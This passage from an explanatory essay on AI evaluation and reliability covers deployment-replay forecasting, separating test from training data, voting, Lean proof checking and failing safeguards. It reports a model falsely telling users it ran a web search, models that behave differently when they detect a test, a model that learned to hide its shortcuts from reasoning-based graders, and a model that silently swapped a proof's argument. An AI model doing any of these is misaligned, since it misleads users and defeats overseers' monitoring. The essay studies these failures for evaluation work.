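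GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. If a model misbehaved only in conversations it classified as real, traditional tests would almost never reveal the problem, but about 95 per cent of replayed conversations would give the model an opportunity to misbehave.

Better test scores don't always mean fewer failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared forecasts from replayed conversations with what happened after several GPT-5 releases. It did the same for OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the frequency of some kind of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The existing tests correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in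 seven of the 13, about what chance would give, while the replayed conversations were right in 12.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the existing tests are designed to test how a model copes under pressure. But OpenAI used them in deciding on releases, even though an improvement on them barely predicted whether ordinary users would see less of the same misbehaviour.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. They were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast was 10 bad replies per 100,000, the actual rate might be 15. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model worked about as well overall. The replayed conversations gave the better forecast for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Frequency changed substantially for 11 of the 20, and the replayed conversations gave the better forecast for eight of those.

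The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and tells the user it ran a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error more to imperfect simulation of the model's tools than to changes in users' requests, and calculate that with perfect simulation their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Yet an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed the behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. The method may therefore be better at finding new faults than at predicting how common they will be.

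More realistic simulation seems achievable even for AI agents, whose tools read and change files. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools, using a copy of the project's files and a record of earlier responses. A program then did no better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from real ones.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. If each of OpenAI's users sent one message a week, a failure at that rate would still occur 6,000 times a week. Old conversations also cannot show what people will do with new abilities. And because the new model writes only one reply in each conversation, with the earlier replies coming from the old model, a replay might miss a chatbot whose own replies gradually make a quarrel worse, as Sydney's seem to have done.

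Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can do something similar with public ones. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

### Keeping measurement apart from training

Wrong answer keys, undisclosed settings and leaked questions are faults of particular benchmarks, and people can correct them without changing how developers train models. Training towards a test makes even these faults worse. If a wrong answer key determines the reward, for example, the model will learn the wrong answer instead of just losing a point.

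When a benchmark is also a training target and its grader can be fooled, hidden shortcuts and grader-pleasing can affect it however carefully people write its questions. Few graders are immune. Programs that check mathematical proofs nearly are, but no comparable check exists for honesty or good advice. Evaluation awareness depends partly on the benchmark's design, because the clues that reveal a test are specific to that test, but training against graders also seems to make models better at noticing such clues.

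Developers can respond by using some tests to improve a model and reserving others for measurement. Google's accident shows why the reserved tests are needed. The words in the model's reasoning had become a target and were no longer informative, but the signs in its solutions still exposed the cheating. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that existing signals could reveal if somebody monitored them from failures that no available signal could reveal. Google's failure was of the first kind only because Google had a second measure to check.

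A test can overstate a model's ability even if its questions were left out of training. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each able to answer 80 per cent of questions, and tries them all on the same private test of 500 questions. If their mistakes are independent, the highest score will be about 83 per cent by luck alone. A developer who advertises that score overstates the version's ability by about three points, even without having seen the questions. On a fresh test, the same version would score about 80 per cent.

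Keeping the questions used to improve a model separate from those used to measure it has drawbacks. A developer with 1,000 good questions who reserves half for measurement has only 500 from which to learn what to fix. The measurement also becomes less precise. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, the margin of error rises from about 1.4 percentage points on 1,000 questions to 1.9 on 500. The worst drawback arises when the reserved test reveals a serious fault and the developer wants to train the model on the examples that exposed it. Doing so may well improve the model, but those examples can no longer show whether the fault has gone or has only become harder to see.

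One compromise is to test a model on a set of questions, then move them into training and write new ones for the next model. Replayed conversations make this easier for a large company because users supply new prompts every day. The graders are harder to replace. OpenAI finalizes its graders before a release so that it can compare forecasts with results, and some of them rely on the model's written reasoning. If a model learned in training to leave its shortcuts out of that reasoning, as happened in Google's run, new conversations would not restore those graders' ability to detect them.

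## Building dependable systems from models that err

A released model will still make mistakes, however carefully its developers design their tests. People who hold the benchmark view may conclude that developers should keep testing until the failures are gone, while those who hold the intrinsic view may conclude that nobody should depend on the system because it will always fail sometimes. Both conclusions assume that a dependable system needs a model that no longer fails.

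Engineers have long built dependable systems from parts that fail. As Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, computer memory occasionally flips a bit, but error correction lets people treat it as error-free. The simplest method stores each bit three times and takes the majority value. If each copy has an independent one in 1,000 chance of flipping, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million. Developers of AI systems can also limit what a model has to handle, compare several of its answers, or check its output before anyone acts on it.

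### Narrowing the use

A chatbot that answers questions about one company's contracts can fail in fewer ways than one that answers questions about anything. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into two propositions.

The first concerns an open domain, where users may bring any task. A "fix" here is anything that brings one kind of failure below a chosen rate, such as a calculator for arithmetic mistakes. Suppose new failures never stop appearing, and any finite set of fixes that handles all the earlier failures misses the next one. Then no finite set handles every failure, because a set that handled the first 100 would miss the 101st.

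The assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion, and Arbuzov and colleagues call the result definitional. Like the proofs that every model must err somewhere, the result gives no failure rate.

The second proposition concerns a bounded deployment, which the paper calls a patch. A patch has a settled range of requests, formats, users, information sources and rules, and a settled standard for what counts as a good answer. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that failures within a patch belong to a finite catalogue of C recurring kinds, and that the commonest m kinds cause a share of the errors equal to ln m / ln C. To cut the error rate on difficult decisions from e to ε, it is then enough to fix the commonest

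m = C^(1 − ε/e)

kinds, rounded up. With 17 kinds, halving the error rate takes five fixes, and cutting it to a tenth takes 13. The rate applies to each difficult decision, however, so long jobs remain hard.

Published error taxonomies give some support to the idea of a small catalogue of errors. ErrorAtlas sorted the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, and the few most common categories contained most of the failures. On HumanEval, a programming test, two types of error message accounted for 86 per cent of the failures of 14 models. This second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost three quarters of those failures were "AssertionErrors", which on this test usually mean only that the program ran and gave a wrong answer. Programs can give wrong answers for many reasons, and no single fix addresses them all. The rest were "NameErrors", in which a program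 uses a name it never defined, and an automatic check can catch many of those.

Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the catalogue is finite and have not shown it. They also assume that the number of known kinds grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. They base this on the final counts in three taxonomies, which list roughly 8 to 20 categories for 10,000 to 300,000 failures. Nobody has published a curve showing how the count rises as failures accumulate within one deployment. The taxonomies also come largely from benchmarks, and the researchers who built them chose how finely to divide the categories. The theory remains untested on AI agents. If the logarithmic assumption is about right, rare kinds are hard to find. By the paper's estimate, discovering five more kinds takes about 15 times as many observed failures, and discovering ten more takes about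 220 times as many.

Some fixes completely prevent one kind of failure, but other kinds often remain. In constrained decoding, the software around a model gives zero probability to any token that would break a required format. This could have stopped the customer-service model from making up commands, but not from picking the wrong one. When a model wrote programs to do its arithmetic, its accuracy on school maths problems with awkward numbers rose from 20.1 to 61.5 per cent, and the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problems.

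Restricting a model to a narrow use also works only while that use stays the same. Microsoft's Sydney and the program that picked search results for a German university both failed once their use changed. Arbuzov and colleagues call such a change a patch shift, and warn that fixes chosen for the old conditions may not cover the new ones. Developers can use a program to reject requests outside the intended use, but that program will sometimes err too. General assistants such as ChatGPT cannot be restricted to a narrow use without losing what makes them useful.

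### Repeating the question and voting

Voting can reduce errors even when nobody knows what causes them. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent. A majority of five is right whenever at least three of the answers are right, and the probability of that is

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991

Five answers therefore cut the error rate from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

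Majority voting works only if the errors are independent. If all five attempts fail on the same tenth of the questions, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time, as often as a single answer, and costs five times as much. Many models probably fall between these two cases. Suppose a model always fails on 5 per cent of questions and loses another 5 percentage points of accuracy to random errors on the rest. Voting then raises its accuracy from 90 to about 94.9 per cent, because it removes nearly all of the random errors but none of the systematic ones.

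Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model is right only 40 per cent of the time and its wrong attempts all give the same answer, a majority of five is right just 32 per cent of the time. Using five different models may make the errors less alike, but not necessarily independent, since models learn from much of the same text. The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment also failed together, even though they were written separately.

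### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of finishing. In earlier tests, leading models usually failed beyond five or six disks.

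The researchers' system made a separate request to the model for every move. Each prompt gave the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong attempts agree on the same mistake (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

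pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The table uses this formula to calculate the chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error.

| Model's error rate per move | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 34% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 97.6% |

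Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the chance of a wrong decision by roughly the model's error rate, so a small increase in the lead can offset a very large increase in the number of moves. With a lead of three and GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small and cheap model, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The errors were not perfectly independent. A few positions had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. To limit shared errors, the system discarded any reply that ran past 750 tokens or used the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter replies, which suggests that a long reply to such a simple question was a sign of confusion.

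The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Each position had one correct next move, and every prompt included a strategy known to work and everything else the model needed to find that move. A program could also tell at once whether two replies agreed. Few tasks have all these features. Five drafts of a condolence letter, for example, will all differ, so another program must decide which ones are equivalent before matching replies can be counted, and that program may be wrong.

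Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether unreliable steps could produce a reliable result, and they distinguished carrying out a plan from the insight needed to devise one. Insight may involve uncertainty that voting cannot remove, and some important tasks may not divide into small enough steps. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also had models vote on how to split up a task, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

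### Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, whereas a reliable checker can pick out a right answer that is extremely rare. The dependability of the result then comes mostly from the checker. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, and a checker accepts every valid proof but also one invalid proof in a billion. About one accepted proof in a million will be wrong. If the checker instead accepts one invalid proof in 100, about 91 per cent of the accepted proofs will be wrong, because the model produces so many more invalid proofs than valid ones.

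One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. The hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, lie on a single line, except for some well-understood ones. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, which is far too much for a person to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean called the kernel checks it instead, applying fundamental rules of logic to make sure there are no gaps.

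The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven to reject any incorrect proof. They ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

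Alpöge said that the proof contained a lot of obvious garbage but still compiled (HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*). Five days after its release, other Anthropic staff and Claude produced a version with 76,000 lines, a cut of 99.6 per cent, which also passed independent checks (Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*). Claude can make mistakes like any language model, but a mistaken step would have stopped the proof from passing. A checker of this kind rejects wrong answers, but it cannot ensure that the model ever finds a right one.

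The same approach works for some software. The presentation *Lean*, by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program, and proved the new version correct. The theorem, printed in slides from Lean (2026), states that compressing any data within a stated size limit and then decompressing it returns the original. Tests could not establish this because there are far too many possible inputs to try. But a program that never changed the data at all would also satisfy the theorem, without compressing anything. The AI's version also passed zlib's ordinary test suite, which can cover properties that the theorem omits.

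### What the checker does not cover

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have worded it to fit the proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved the version in Mathlib. Specialists therefore had to judge a short statement and the definitions behind it, instead of 17 million lines of reasoning.

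In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and described this as part of a famous prize problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem specifically excludes unless further properties are also proved. This is one critic's reading, but no proof checker could settle the objection, because the code may be flawless and still not prove what the announcement led readers to expect.

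A machine-checked proof also doesn't guarantee that the written version of the argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model replaced the argument with a correct one based on (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so. Lean accepted the result, although the written argument was wrong.

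Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five and so proves something weaker. They do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Readers can therefore rely on the code for the main theorem but have to check separately any step they want to reuse from the paper.

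Checkers can also contain bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a fault in Lean's kernel that, in summer 2026, briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. This is why the Riemann checks used kernels written separately in different programming languages. Separate kernels could still share a mistake, but a kernel is small enough for people to study closely or prove correct, which nobody can do with a language model.

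### Work that no program can check

A sound checker needs an exact definition of success, and most requests to a chatbot don't have one. If someone asks whether to leave a job, no program can compare the advice with a correct answer. A program can check that a suggested drug dose falls within the printed range, but not that the drug suits a patient who forgot to mention kidney disease. Even in mathematics, people often go without the strongest check. When OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, not all came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that some of those without them could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

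Actions are harder to check than answers because they have to be checked before they are taken. Software can block a payment above a set amount or an email to an address outside the company, but it cannot easily detect whether a polite message will offend an old friend. Any check that covers only the actions agents take will also miss omissions, such as the agents' failure to collect a child from school.

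Developers can use a second language model as a checker where nothing better exists. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's replies are wrong, and the second model catches 76 per cent of those (the rate for the automatic grader in Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment) without rejecting any good ones. The error rate among accepted replies falls to 2.6 per cent. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it provides far less assurance than Lean does. The improvement may also be smaller if the two models share misconceptions, or if a developer trains the first model to satisfy the second.

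### Safeguards that fail

Every safeguard adds another part that can fail. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen kinds of failure in systems built around language models, five of which arise in the system surrounding the model. A model may call a tool that does not exist, or call the right tool and find that it has broken or changed its data format. Agents that work together may lose track of their shared information. A reply may be valid in form but violate a business rule, and cost-cutting may make answers worse without triggering an alert.

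These failures can spread because each part of a system relies on the output of the others. If a request passes through five components that each work 99 per cent of the time, all five will work only about 95 per cent of the time. Vinay also points out that people and programs may skip checks when a model's reply sounds certain. A safeguard can have the same effect if staff stop reading replies because they believe a program has already checked them.

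The cost of voting can cancel out its benefit. A company that pays for five answers to each question may switch to a cheaper model to stay within its budget. If the cheaper model is right 70 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five will be right 84 per cent of the time. A single answer from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would be more reliable.

A developer also has to decide what happens when a safeguard breaks. If a checker stops responding, the system can either withhold all replies or let them through unchecked. Withholding makes sense for payments, where a delay does less harm than an error, but it could be dangerous for a service that passes on emergency calls.

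### What benchmarks are for in such a system

Benchmarks are still necessary in systems like these, but the most accurate model is not always the best component. Before attempting the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on randomly chosen moves with known answers. They used each model's error rate to calculate the voting lead it would need and the cost of the full run. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors per move, but GPT-4.1-mini could reach the same overall reliability at much lower cost because voting compensated for its extra errors.

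Developers of a voting system also need to test whether errors coincide, because average accuracy doesn't measure this. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. That is good evidence that most of its errors were independent. But by the rule of three, as many as about 300 moves in the full puzzle could still go wrong twice in a row. The move that needed 18 rounds shows why a developer should allow for a few such cases.

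For a system deployed for a limited set of tasks, developers can build tests from recorded failures, count how often each kind occurs, and fix the most common first. A sudden rise in failures that fit no known kind may mean that the way the system is used has changed. To test a checker that screens the model's outputs, developers can give it outputs they know are wrong and count how many it accepts. When good outputs are rare, as in the search for a proof, that count matters more than the model's accuracy.

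Developers also need to test the complete system, since Grok's offensive posts came from an update to the code around the model. Vinay argues that existing benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning but give little information about whether a system stays stable over time or works properly with other software. Updating the model can break behaviour that used to be reliable, so developers have to retest the whole system whenever they change the model, even if the new one scores higher on every public benchmark.
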